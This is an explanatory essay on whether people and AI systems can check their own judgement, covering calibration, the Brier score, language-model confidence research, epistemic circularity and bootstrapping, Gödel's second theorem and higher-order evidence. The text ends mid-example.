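# Can a mind check its own judgement? Self-assessment and outside correction in people and AI systems

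## What is being checked when you check your own judgement?

When people or AI systems assess their own judgement, they estimate how far to trust a conclusion they have reached. Psychologists study this ability as metacognition, and philosophers discuss the doubts it raises as epistemic self-doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of a doctor who has just settled on a diagnosis she is sure of: embolism, a blockage (usually a blood clot) that has travelled through the bloodstream and lodged in a vessel. Then someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She can go back over the work-up herself or ask a colleague to look at the case.

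When she asks whether she should be so sure, she might mean three different things. She might be asking whether she is a good diagnostician, whose way of reading symptoms and scans usually leads to the right diagnosis. She might be asking whether she has made a mistake this time, such as misreading a lab value or overlooking a drug the patient takes. Or she might accept that she can't rule out a mistake, and only want to know how confident she should be that it's an embolism, say 95% or 70%.

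A self-check can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. An excellent doctor may have mixed up two patients' blood results this morning, and her good record won't help her find the mistake. If she does find it, she may still not know whether to be 95% or 70% confident in the corrected diagnosis. A mediocre doctor who is right six times in ten is well calibrated if she says she is 60% confident.

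Researchers have mostly studied these questions separately. *The future of metacognition research* distinguishes "local" judgements, about a single answer, from "global" ones, such as how people rank their own driving or intelligence, and notes that most research on confidence has studied local judgements. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, report that people often notice their mistakes without feedback. But someone who notices a mistyped digit may still be badly wrong about her overall ability.

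Overconfidence and underconfidence both matter in practice. According to *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, an overconfident doctor may stop considering alternatives too early, while one who doubts a correct diagnosis may order tests the patient doesn't need.

### Checking from inside and from outside

The diagnosis, like a forecast or a quiz answer, is a first-order judgement, meaning a judgement about the world. Her estimate of whether the diagnosis is right is a judgement about that judgement, which *Metacognition* (Fleming, Dolan and Frith, 2012) calls second-order.

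If she goes back over the work-up, she is doing internal monitoring, which means checking the judgement with her own resources, without learning the true answer or anyone else's view. External correction is revision prompted by something outside her, such as an outcome, an instrument, a colleague or (in mathematics) a program that verifies proofs. Rereading the chart counts as internal, even though the chart is outside her, because she interprets it with the same training and the same tired brain. A new scan counts as external. The remark about her sleep is hard to classify because it comes from another person but contains no information about the patient.

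The distinction matters because of error correlation, the degree to which a judgement and the check on it go wrong together. If the doctor misread a scan because she never learned to recognise a certain pattern, she will probably misread it again and feel reassured. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a small study in dermatology, suggests that doctors need the same knowledge to make a diagnosis as to judge how confident to be in it. A colleague may make some of the same errors, particularly if they trained together, so an outside check isn't automatically independent.

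But nobody can wait for outside checks every time. *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* points out that the results of real decisions are often ambiguous or delayed, and some never arrive. If the patient recovers after treatment for embolism, she may have had an embolism or recovered from something else.

### Putting numbers on confidence

From here on, confidence means the probability an agent gives to its own judgement being correct. People easily confuse two of its properties.

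Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are correct. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) apply the same test to people and language models. If a person or model reports 75% confidence on each of many questions, 75% of those answers should be correct.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates an agent's right answers from its wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell them apart, and 1 means perfect separation. As *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, only the ranking matters,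 so the AUC stays the same if every confidence rating drops by ten points.

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a quiz-taker whose confidence ratings perfectly separate her right answers from her wrong ones but are far too high. She gives 90% to every answer she gets right and 80% to every answer she gets wrong, and she is right 60% of the time. Someone who knew that she gives 80% only to wrong answers could discard all her errors, but no one could learn this from her ratings alone. Fleming and Lau also explain why a single overall self-rating, such as "my memory is a 4 out of 10", is hard to interpret. If it doesn't match test results, the person may be using the scale modestly or boastfully, or may be unaware of their errors, and one number isn't enough to tell which.

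The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average, over all the statements, of the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$ (1 if the statement proves true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He worried that forecasters were "hedging", choosing forecasts to suit the scoring system instead of saying what they expected. His original version added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so its scores ran from 0 to 2, twice those of the version now used for yes-or-no questions.

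Why does squaring the gap discourage hedging? Suppose a statement has probability $q$ of being true and the forecaster says $p$. Her expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

She can't change the last term, which reflects how uncertain the matter is. The other term is zero only when $p=q$, so misstating the probability by some amount raises her expected penalty by the square of that amount, as Hoessly (2025) also shows in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. If the score used the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it, a forecaster who believes 80% would have an incentive to exaggerate, because her expected penalty would be $0.8(1-p)+0.2p=0.8-0.6p$, which is smallest when she claims 100%.

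Statisticians call a score "proper" if a forecaster minimises her expected score by reporting what she believes. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines that expectation using the forecaster's own beliefs, so a proper score gives her a reason to report them honestly, whether or not they are accurate.

### Two forecasters

Suppose Ruth rates every statement in a long list as 50% likely to be true, and half of them are. The gap between her rating and the truth is always 0.5, so her Brier score is 0.25. She is calibrated, since half the statements she rates at 50% are true, but her ratings are the same for true and false statements.

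Karl always says either 99% or 1%, and he is on the right side 80% of the time with each number. His penalty is 0.0001 when he is right and 0.9801 when he is wrong, an average of about 0.196. He beats Ruth despite being badly overconfident, which illustrates one of Hoessly's warnings, that a low Brier score doesn't prove good calibration. If Karl made the same calls but said 80% instead of 99% and 20% instead of 1%, his score would fall to 0.16.

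Allan Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, which Fleming and Lau describe, shows where the improvement comes from. The score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus "resolution", a credit for sorting the statements into groups with different rates of truth.

| Forecasts | Outcome variance | Calibration penalty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
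| Ruth: 50% on everything | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Karl: 99% or 1% | 0.25 | 0.0361 | 0.09 | 0.1961 |
| Karl's calls at 80% or 20% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Karl's resolution measures how well he separates true statements from false ones, which is first-order skill. His confidence doesn't separate his own right answers from his wrong ones at all. Saying "1%" amounts to answering "false" with 99% confidence, so he has the same confidence in every answer he gives, and the AUC of that confidence is 0.5. Changing his numbers to 80% and 20% makes his confidence match how often he is right, but he still can't tell which of his answers are wrong.

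Nobody could know to make the change without a record of outcomes, or something that stands in for one, because Karl's answer sheet would look the same if he were right 99% of the time. Karl is especially unlikely to think of it himself. If he sincerely believes his 99%, he expects a score of about 0.01, and he would expect a switch to 80% to worsen it to about 0.046.

In a real series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier discussed, it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecaster had given a chance of 80% or more. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. He thought experience with the score, which can only be calculated if someone records whether it rained, would teach anyone who claimed unjustified certainty that he was "fooling nobody but himself".

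Karl needs only a short record to discredit the 99% figure. If he really were right 99% of the time, he would make two or more mistakes in ten forecasts only about 0.4% of the time. He needs a longer record to find the number that should replace it. After 25 forecasts, the standard error on an 80% success rate is still eight percentage points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no one could gather enough evidence even in a lifetime to be certain how their confidence on a given matter relates to the truth, although they can form a reasonable estimate.

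A track record also measures accuracy only on the kind of case it came from. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that you can't determine a classifier's accuracy on new cases without assuming something about how they differ from the old ones. This is true even if you know everything about the old cases, including the right answers, and everything about the new ones except the right answers.

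Suppose our doctor moves to another hospital and sees a different mix of symptoms. That mix may be all that has changed, so that each set of symptoms still points to the same diseases with the same probabilities. Or each disease may still cause the same symptoms as often as before, but some diseases are more common at the new hospital. Both assumptions can fit the symptoms she sees and still give different estimates of her error rate. She has to find out which one holds, or collect outcomes for her new patients.

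### Can anything stand in for outcomes?

Some recent work on language models seems to calibrate confidence without using correct answers. A model can state a confidence figure along with its answer. It can also judge afterwards whether the answer is true, and the probability it gives to the word "True" is a second measure of its confidence. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) used no correct answers when they trained a model to move its stated figure towards a version of this second measure that takes rival answers into account. On one small model, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.170 to 0.050.

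The second measure has to be better calibrated to begin with. Hedna and colleagues chose four models that met this condition, which they could establish only by comparing the models' answers with correct ones. When they trained the same small model towards a different internal signal, the consistency of its answers across ten attempts, the gap grew to 0.432. The model had been repeating its mistakes with high confidence. They advise checking that the signal tracks correctness before using such a method. On three of the four models, discrimination got worse even as calibration improved.

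*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an earlier version of the model as its reference, from before the training that turns it into an assistant. These earlier versions are often better calibrated, which researchers again learned by comparing confidence with correct answers. Both methods depend on outcomes that someone used earlier to decide which signal to trust.

*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) shows that you can estimate the accuracy of each judge in a group of three or more from their pattern of agreement, without knowing the correct answers. This requires that the judges' errors are independent and that most of the judges do better than chance.

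The simplest case works like this. Half the statements are true, and each judge answers +1 for true or −1 for false. Define a judge's edge as twice his accuracy minus one, so that Karl, at 80%, has an edge of 0.6. If errors are independent, the covariance between two judges' answers (a measure of how far they agree beyond chance) equals the product of their edges. Give Karl two companions with accuracies of 70% and 60%, and therefore edges of 0.4 and 0.2. Karl's covariances with them are 0.24 and 0.12, and theirs with each other is 0.08. Multiply Karl's two figures, divide by the third, and the result is 0.36, the square of his edge. An observer who sees only the three answer sheets can recover his 80% and tell him to stop saying 99%. (The assumption about beating chance is there because three judges who were all wrong as often as these are right would produce the same covariances.)

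The calculation works only if the errors are independent. If the companions were two copies of Karl who made the same mistakes he does, all three covariances would be 1, and the calculation would give Karl an accuracy of 100%, whatever his real accuracy. Similarly, a tired doctor who reads the same chart three times and finds an embolism each time may be repeating the same mistake.

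## Can a faculty show that it is reliable without arguing in a circle?

In *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid wrote that if a man's honesty is in question, it would be ridiculous to settle the matter by asking him whether he is honest. An honest man and a liar would both say yes. Reid thought it was just as absurd to try to prove by reasoning that our reasoning is sound. Descartes, for example, had tried to prove that whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly was true, but he accepted the premises of his proof because he perceived them clearly and distinctly.

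Philosophers now call this problem epistemic circularity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines it as defending the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source. The source may be a faculty, such as eyesight, memory or reasoning, or an instrument, such as a fuel gauge. Our tired doctor can ask a colleague instead of relying on her own judgement, but she still has to hear and understand the answer. Any check she makes will rely on at least one of her faculties.

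### Alston's track-record argument

The American philosopher William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is to point to its record:

1. On one occasion someone believed, from looking, that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and there was.
2. On another occasion someone believed, from looking, that there was a tree in front of him, and there was.
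3. The list goes on through a large and carefully chosen sample, in which 97% of the beliefs are true.
4. Therefore sense perception is reliable.

However much outside evidence the person who compiles the list collects, she has to rely on her own senses to know that there really was a goldfinch. If she looks for herself, she is using perception. If she sets up a camera, someone has to look at the photograph, or at the output of a machine that reads it. She might argue that sciences based on observation make successful predictions, but she finds out by observing whether a prediction succeeded. If other people confirm what she saw, she has to hear or read what they tell her.

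The argument is circular because of her grounds for accepting the first premise, which is about a goldfinch and makes no claim about perception in general. If someone kept asking why she believed there was a goldfinch, she would eventually have to answer that people can generally trust their eyes. This isn't circularity in the usual logical sense, because the conclusion doesn't appear among the premises. Alston adds that it depends on our situation and not on the argument itself, since a creature that could learn about goldfinches without using its senses could give the same argument without circularity.

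Alston thought that the argument could still justify its conclusion. Suppose you are justified in believing that there is a goldfinch whenever it looks to you as if there is one and you have no good reason to think otherwise. Then you can accept the premises without first having a justified belief that your eyes are reliable. You only rely on your eyes in practice, and you can infer from the premises by ordinary induction that perception is reliable.

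Some philosophers object that what you see can't justify a belief unless you already have a justified belief that your eyes are reliable. Alston replied that this demand never ends. If the way something looks isn't enough without a justified belief that such appearances are reliable, then adding that belief shouldn't be enough either, unless you also have a justified belief that the combination is reliable. At some point you have to accept that something justifies a belief without first proving that it does, and he saw no reason not to do so at the start.

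Alston thought that you can't have "full reflective justification". To get it, you would have to show that you are justified in accepting every premise you use, and then do the same for the premises you used to show that. He argued that anyone who tries this will soon need the reliability of perception as a premise, which makes the argument circular in the ordinary logical sense. He didn't think this was a reason for scepticism, since people can be justified in believing things without having shown that they are.

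He was less content with this result in a later book, from 1993, where he complains that it offers "a stone instead of bread" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The track-record argument works only if perception is in fact reliable, and the same is true of a crystal-ball gazer's argument for her ball. If the ball is reliable, she can use it to confirm its past pronouncements and conclude from this record that it is reliable. We ask whether a source is reliable because we want to know which sources to trust, and this test doesn't help us choose between eyesight and a crystal ball.

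### Roxanne's fuel gauge

An example that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000 suggests that the argument has a fault besides being unable to persuade someone who already doubts perception, because nobody in the example doubts anything.

Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable. In the version in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013), she also has no other way of telling how much fuel there is. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She compares the reading with this belief and records that the gauge was right. The next day it reads "¼" and she does the same. After ten days she has recorded ten correct readings out of ten, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

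Vogel called this bootstrapping, and he used it against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge is reliable, and so are her eyesight and her use of induction. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she has learned that her gauge works, though she never checked it. Richard Fumerton had made a similar objection in 1995. He wrote, "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" and concluded that any theory that lets you do so is false.

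Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the trouble affects any theory, not only reliabilism, on which a source can give you knowledge before you know the source is reliable. On such a theory, you could use the source to collect some facts, compare them with what the source told you, and learn that it is reliable. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge.

Defenders of reliabilism have tried to keep the theory without approving of Roxanne's reasoning. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that fairly modest restrictions on this kind of reasoning are enough to block the objection, and that banning it altogether would go too far. *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge* attributes the problem to an overly crude idea of what "reliable" means.

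Roxanne's later steps are hard to fault. If she may believe that the tank is full and that the gauge reads "full", she can hardly refuse to believe that the gauge was right, and if she may believe that it was right ten times running, she can hardly stay undecided about whether it works. Barnett points out that a gauge that showed one of five readings at random would be right ten times in a row only about once in ten million tries. He concludes that her mistake came on the first day, when she believed the reading outright. She should have given it only as much confidence as the gauge's "expected reliability", which is the average of the accuracies it might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

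Suppose the gauge has only two readings, "more than half full" and "less than half full". A working gauge is right 95% of the time and a broken one 50% of the time. Roxanne thinks hers is as likely to be working as broken, and she has no idea how full the tank is. Averaged over the two cases, the gauge has a 72.5% chance of being right, so when it reads "more than half full" she should be 72.5% confident that the tank is more than half full.

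By Bayes' theorem, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the gauge works by the probability of that evidence if the gauge works, divided by its probability if the gauge is broken. Roxanne's evidence is that the reading matches her belief about the tank. She copied that belief from the reading, so a match is certain in both cases:

$$\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{works})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{broken})}=\frac{1}{1}=1.$$

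The odds stay even no matter how many days she continues. Suppose she instead treats each 72.5% as a certainty and writes down "gauge correct" every day. A working gauge is correct 95% of the time and a broken one 50%, so she multiplies the odds by 1.9 each time. After five days she is 96% sure that the gauge works, and after ten days 99.8%, though she has learned nothing about it. One proposed rule, which Barnett credits to Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me*, bans "no-lose investigations" like this one, which can't produce evidence against the thing they are supposed to test.

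### Checking the gauge with a dipstick

Now give Roxanne a dipstick that is right 90% of the time. Its errors are independent of the gauge's, so the dipstick is no more likely to be wrong when the gauge is wrong. The two instruments match when both are right or both are wrong. If the gauge works, the probability of a match is

$$0.95\times0.90+0.05\times0.10=0.86,$$

and if it is broken, the probability is

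$$0.50\times0.90+0.50\times0.10=0.50.$$

Each match therefore multiplies the odds by 0.86/0.50, or 1.72. Five matches in a row multiply them by about 15, which takes Roxanne from even odds to about 94%. That is slightly less than the 96% she reached by bootstrapping, but this time she has a reason to believe it.

A comparison can also count against the gauge. A mismatch has a probability of 0.14 if the gauge works and 0.50 if it is broken, so it cuts the odds that the gauge works to a little over a quarter of what they were. Four matches and one mismatch would leave her 71% confident that it works. A mismatch shouldn't surprise her, because even with a working gauge, five comparisons will include at least one mismatch more than half the time.

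The result depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. The wet line on a dipstick can be hard to read, and Roxanne has usually looked at the gauge just before. Suppose that on half of the days, chosen at random, she sees whatever line the gauge led her to expect. A match is certain on those days, so five matches raise her confidence only to 75%.

| What Roxanne compares the gauge with | Chance of a match if the gauge works | Chance of a match if it is broken | Probability that it works after five matches |
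|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief, copied from the gauge | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The dipstick, when the gauge influences half her readings | 0.93 | 0.75 | 75% |
| The dipstick, read independently | 0.86 | 0.50 | 94% |

### Does the dipstick need checking too?

A sceptic will reply that Roxanne now has to trust the dipstick, which raises the same problem. If the dipstick is no better than a coin toss, it has a 50% chance of matching the gauge whether or not the gauge works, so a match is no evidence that the gauge is reliable.

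Still, the dipstick and the gauge can support each other even if she is sure of neither beforehand. Suppose she thinks the dipstick is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time), and has the same doubts about the gauge as before. A match has a probability of 0.86 if both instruments are good and 0.50 otherwise. After five matches, she should be about 89% confident in each of them.

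Roxanne still has to assume that her instruments' errors are independent, and she must be able to rule out instruments that are systematically wrong. If someone has wired the gauge backwards and numbered the dipstick upside down, the two will match just as often as a pair of good instruments. If she thinks each instrument is as likely to be backwards as to be good, any number of matches will leave the gauge's expected reliability at 50%. The same problem arose in estimating judges' accuracy from their agreement.

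Roxanne also sees both instruments with the same eyes, remembers the matches with the same memory and works out the odds with the same reasoning. She could ask a friend to check all of that, but she would have to use the same faculties to understand and remember what the friend said.

This is a version of what the ancient Greek sceptics knew as the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out as two claims. The first is that you can know that a belief from some source is true only if you first know that the source is reliable. The second is that you can know that the source is reliable only if you first know that some of its beliefs are true. You might check those beliefs against a second source, but you would first have to know that it is reliable, which would take a third. Nobody has an endless supply of sources, so you eventually come back to one you have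 already used, and if both claims are right, nobody knows anything.

Someone who rejects the first claim can start with the goldfinch and infer that eyesight is reliable, but must then explain why Roxanne can't do the same with her gauge. Reid rejected the second claim. He held that the reliability of our faculties is a first principle, which we know directly through common sense rather than by inference. But if common sense is also how we know that common sense is reliable, this seems an even easier way to gain such knowledge than bootstrapping. The encyclopedia compares it to believing that a guru is reliable because he says he is, without collecting examples of his being right.

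Crispin Wright has suggested that we are entitled by default to assume that our faculties are reliable, because no one could investigate anything otherwise. The obvious objection is that this only shows that trusting our faculties is a sensible policy. A sceptic can agree with that and still ask for a reason to think that they are reliable.

### Defences of circular support

If everyone has to rely on faculties that no one can check from outside, perhaps some circles are harmless. Michael Bergmann distinguishes malignant from benign circularity by whether the person doubts the faculty. Suppose you suspect that your colour vision is faulty. You then lose your justification for believing what you see about colours, and forming more beliefs about colours can't restore it. The doctor who learns how long she has been awake is in a similar position. But if you neither doubt a faculty nor have reason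 to, Bergmann thinks a circular argument can give you knowledge that it is reliable.

Roxanne's case is a problem for this view because she doesn't doubt her gauge. She has never found out anything about it, yet her ten days of notes still seem worthless.

Ernest Sosa distinguishes "animal" knowledge, which requires only a true belief from a reliable source, from "reflective" knowledge, which also requires a coherent view of one's own sources and why they can be trusted. On his account, we first gain a great deal of animal knowledge through perception, then use it to work out that perception is reliable, which turns the animal knowledge into reflective knowledge. Cohen and James Van Cleve object that the reasoning is the same as before, so reflective knowledge comes just as easily.

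Steup (2019), in *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge*, argues that you can't know things through perception without knowing that perception is reliable, or the other way round, but that you can have both kinds of knowledge at once, so neither has to come first. This would explain how anyone can come to have them when each depends on the other. It seems less able to explain why a crystal-ball gazer can't gain knowledge in the same way, since her beliefs about the future and her belief that the ball is reliable could also depend on each other.

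In *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, Steup (2013) calls it foolish to confirm a crystal ball's reliability by consulting it, because it is so plainly unreliable, and dogmatic to trust a witness only because he says he is reliable. But Steup thinks you can learn something about a witness by critically examining a rich body of his testimony. This is plausible because a long and detailed story gives a false witness many chances to contradict himself.

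Barnett suggests instead that we shouldn't treat our own faculties like gauges. You need a reason to think a gauge is reliable before you believe its readings. If you don't need such a reason before you use your own memory or reasoning, there may be nothing wrong with using them to check whether they are reliable. He offers this only as a sketch, and it depends on showing that our faculties deserve this special treatment.

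In *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, Lynch and Silva (2016) think that accepting circular arguments has worse consequences than Alston realised. They imagine Susan, who forms beliefs as most people do, and Sally, who believes she lives in a simulation. When they look at a lake, Susan believes there is a lake, while Sally believes there is only a simulated experience of one. Sally always acts as if the lake were there, so she never gets wet by accident.

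Susan can give a track-record argument for her way of forming beliefs, but she realises that Sally could give one too. Troubled by this, she stops believing that her own way is reliable. Lynch and Silva don't think anyone could blame her. Yet on Alston's view, her argument has justified the belief she has just given up, and she may know that it has. It seems wrong to think that you have good grounds for a belief and still refuse to hold it. Lynch and Silva conclude that circular arguments may fail to justify anything in disagreements of this kind.

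### Why faults are easier to find than reliability

Barnett separates bootstrapping from a second kind of circular check, in which you ask the source directly whether it is reliable. He calls this self-verification. (In research on language models the term usually means something else, a model's judgement of whether its own earlier answer is correct.)

He imagines an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. Carol meets a man who is equally likely to be either, and asks him whether he is a knight. A knight will say yes, and a fool will say yes half the time. If the man says yes, the probability that he is a knight rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Carol has learned something because he might have said no, which would have shown that he was a fool.

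His claim to be a knight is weaker evidence than the same claim about someone else would be. If he had told her that another islander was a knight, and she had started with even odds on that as well, she should have been 3/4 confident in it. A fool who is wrong about someone else may have called a fool a knight or a knight a fool, but a fool who is wrong about himself has always claimed to be a knight.

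Suppose the man might also be a knave, who always answers incorrectly, and that all three possibilities are equally likely. A knave also says yes when asked whether he is a knight. After a yes, the probabilities are 40% for a knight, 40% for a knave and 20% for a fool. The man's expected reliability is still 50%, as it was before Carol asked.

Keith DeRose defended Descartes by pointing out that a faculty can turn out to undermine itself, so if it doesn't, that is some evidence that it is reliable. Barnett replies that this doesn't help against the possibility that worried Descartes, that a demon had made his reason systematically wrong. We would expect a faculty like that to indicate that it was reliable even though it wasn't.

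Random and systematic faults also differ when a source gives no information about itself. Alvin Goldman has suggested that if our eyesight were randomly unreliable, it would produce so many inconsistent beliefs that we would notice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that systematically unreliable eyesight might produce no inconsistencies. Sally's beliefs about lakes, for example, are consistent with one another.

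Roxanne could look for random faults by reading the gauge twice, a minute apart, with the engine off. This is better than comparing a reading with a copy of itself, because the second reading can differ from the first. Suppose she considers three possibilities equally likely: the gauge works, with independent errors on 5% of readings; it gives random readings; or it is stuck on "more than half full". Two readings will match with a probability of 0.905 if the gauge works, 0.5 if it is random and 1 if it is stuck. After five matching pairs, the probability that the gauge is random falls to about 2%, but the probability that it works is only 37%, and the probability that it is stuck rises to 61%. A single mismatch would have ruled out a stuck gauge.

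Contradictions can also show the minimum error rate of a source. Suppose the doctor reads 100 scans for embolism, then reads them all again without recognising them, and reverses her verdict on 20. One of her two verdicts on each of those 20 scans must be wrong, so at least 20 of her 200 verdicts are wrong, an error rate of at least 10%. She can work this out without knowing the right answer for any patient. But if she never reverses a verdict, she can't set an upper limit on her error rate, because she may have made the same mistakes both times.

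### Gödel's second theorem

There is a parallel in mathematical logic. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it can't prove both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to consistent systems that are strong enough to express a certain amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a mechanical procedure could list. No such system can prove the statement that expresses its own consistency. Some weaker systems can, but Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can't.

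An inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement the system can express. If a mathematician derived the consistency of Peano arithmetic from its own axioms, she would therefore have shown, by Gödel's theorem, that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Even without Gödel's theorem, the proof wouldn't reassure anyone, because it would rely on the axioms in question, just as the man in Reid's example would be vouching for his own honesty.

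In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using a form of induction that Peano arithmetic itself can't prove. Someone who doubts Peano arithmetic may also doubt that induction. Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and because it is about formal systems, it doesn't by itself show anything about eyesight or memory.

A consistent system can still prove false statements. Suppose Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, and add the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the enlarged system is still consistent, yet it proves that it is itself inconsistent.

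## Can you rationally doubt your own judgement, and by how much?

If a doctor diagnoses an embolism and then realizes that she has been awake for 36 hours, most people would expect her to become less confident in the diagnosis, even though she has learned nothing new about the patient. Philosophers disagree about whether her confidence should fall and, if so, by how much.

### Why self-doubt looks incoherent

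You can easily think that someone else's belief is false, but it is hard to think so about a belief you still hold. Roy Sorensen described an extreme case, which he called anti-expertise. You are an anti-expert about a statement if you believe it and it is false, or if you don't believe it and it is true.

You are an anti-expert about a statement if you believe it and it is false, or if you don't believe it and it is true. Suppose you believe that it will rain tomorrow, and you know that you believe it. If you thought you were an anti-expert about this, you would have to believe both that it will rain and that it won't. Suppose instead that you don't believe it will rain, and you know that you don't. Then thinking you were an anti-expert would commit you to believing that it will rain, which is the belief you lack. So nobody who is consistent and knows her own beliefs can think she is an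 anti-expert about a particular statement.

Milder doubts are limited in a similar way. If the doctor is 99% confident of embolism and knows that she is, she can't also think there is a 5% chance that she is confidently wrong. She would then have to think there is at least a 5% chance that it isn't an embolism, when she puts that chance at only 1%.

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, proved limits on how far people can reasonably count themselves mistaken. On their view, if you have evidence that you are an anti-expert, you should conclude that you have been one and change the belief. One objection, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a fault in your past self gives you no reason to revise what you think now. This objection may not be serious, since any belief you review is one you formed earlier, if only a moment ago. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally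 self-ascribed anti-expertise*, also disagrees with Egan and Elga, and describes cases in which real people are more rational for thinking of themselves as anti-experts.

A principle known as self-respect raises the same difficulty for degrees of confidence. If $P(q)$ is your present confidence in a statement $q$, the principle is

$$P(q\mid P(q)=x)=x.$$

In words, supposing that you are 95% confident of embolism, you should be 95% confident of it. This concerns how you assess your own confidence, so it is more than the trivial claim that you have the confidence you have. Someone who thought her 95% was too high would seem to need a smaller number on the right.

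Yet a coherent reasoner who knows her own beliefs can't put a smaller number there. If she is already certain that her confidence in $q$ is $x$, then supposing that it is $x$ adds nothing to what she accepts. Her confidence in $q$ on that supposition is just her confidence in $q$:

$$P(q\mid P(q)=x)=P(q)=x.$$

This seems wrong for the doctor, who apparently has good reason to think that her 95% is too high. She could lower it until she reaches a figure she accepts, but the principle can't help her choose that figure, because she satisfies it at 95%, at 70% and at every other figure. Karl, who says 99% and is right 80% of the time, also satisfies it as long as he is coherent and knows what he believes.

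The problem goes away if she compares her confidence with something other than itself. When she says that 95% is too high, she may mean that an ideally rational person with her evidence would be less confident. Or she may mean that when she is this tired, the diagnoses she is 95% sure of are right less than 95% of the time. She can believe either of these while knowing that she is 95% confident.

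### Evidence about your own thinking

Philosophers call the remark about the doctor's sleep higher-order evidence, because it is evidence about how well she is thinking rather than about the patient. The main example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* is Aisha, who is flying a small unpressurised plane and calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this height get such calculations right only half the time. Her calculation is in fact correct.

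*On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case* (Christensen, 2018) gives the similar example of a medical resident who works out a drug dose and then remembers that he has been awake for 27 hours. Christensen assumes that the resident should become less confident in the dose even if he got it right and his tiredness didn't impair his reasoning.

The difficulty is that Aisha's altitude seems irrelevant to how much fuel she has. If she saw fuel leaking from the tank, she would have evidence against her conclusion. If she learned that the gauge was broken, its reading would no longer be good evidence of how much fuel she had. Her altitude is not evidence against her conclusion, and it does not make the gauge less reliable. A colleague on the ground who did the same calculation from the same readings would have no reason to doubt the result.

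Smithies, in *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*, makes this point about cases where the evidence entails the conclusion. If Aisha has fuel for six hours and needs four, it follows that she has enough. The conclusion still follows if we add the premise that she is short of oxygen, and that premise doesn't make the others less probable. Smithies concludes that her evidence supports her conclusion as strongly as before. He still thinks it would be irrational for her to go on believing it, so he needs an explanation other than weaker evidence.

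In *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, Ye describes the puzzle as a conflict between two plausible principles. One is that a belief is rational if and only if your total evidence supports it. The other is that it's irrational to hold a belief while thinking the process behind it is unreliable. Aisha's evidence seems to support both that she has enough fuel and that her way of reaching that conclusion is unreliable.

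Christensen illustrates how unusual this kind of evidence is by comparing two maths tests. In the first, the examiner has assigned the right answers at random to the letters A to E. Before you read question 8, you think there is a 20% chance that the right answer is C, which is "15". Then you read the question, which asks for 2.5 × (9 − 3), and you can disregard the 20% because you are now almost certain that the answer is C.

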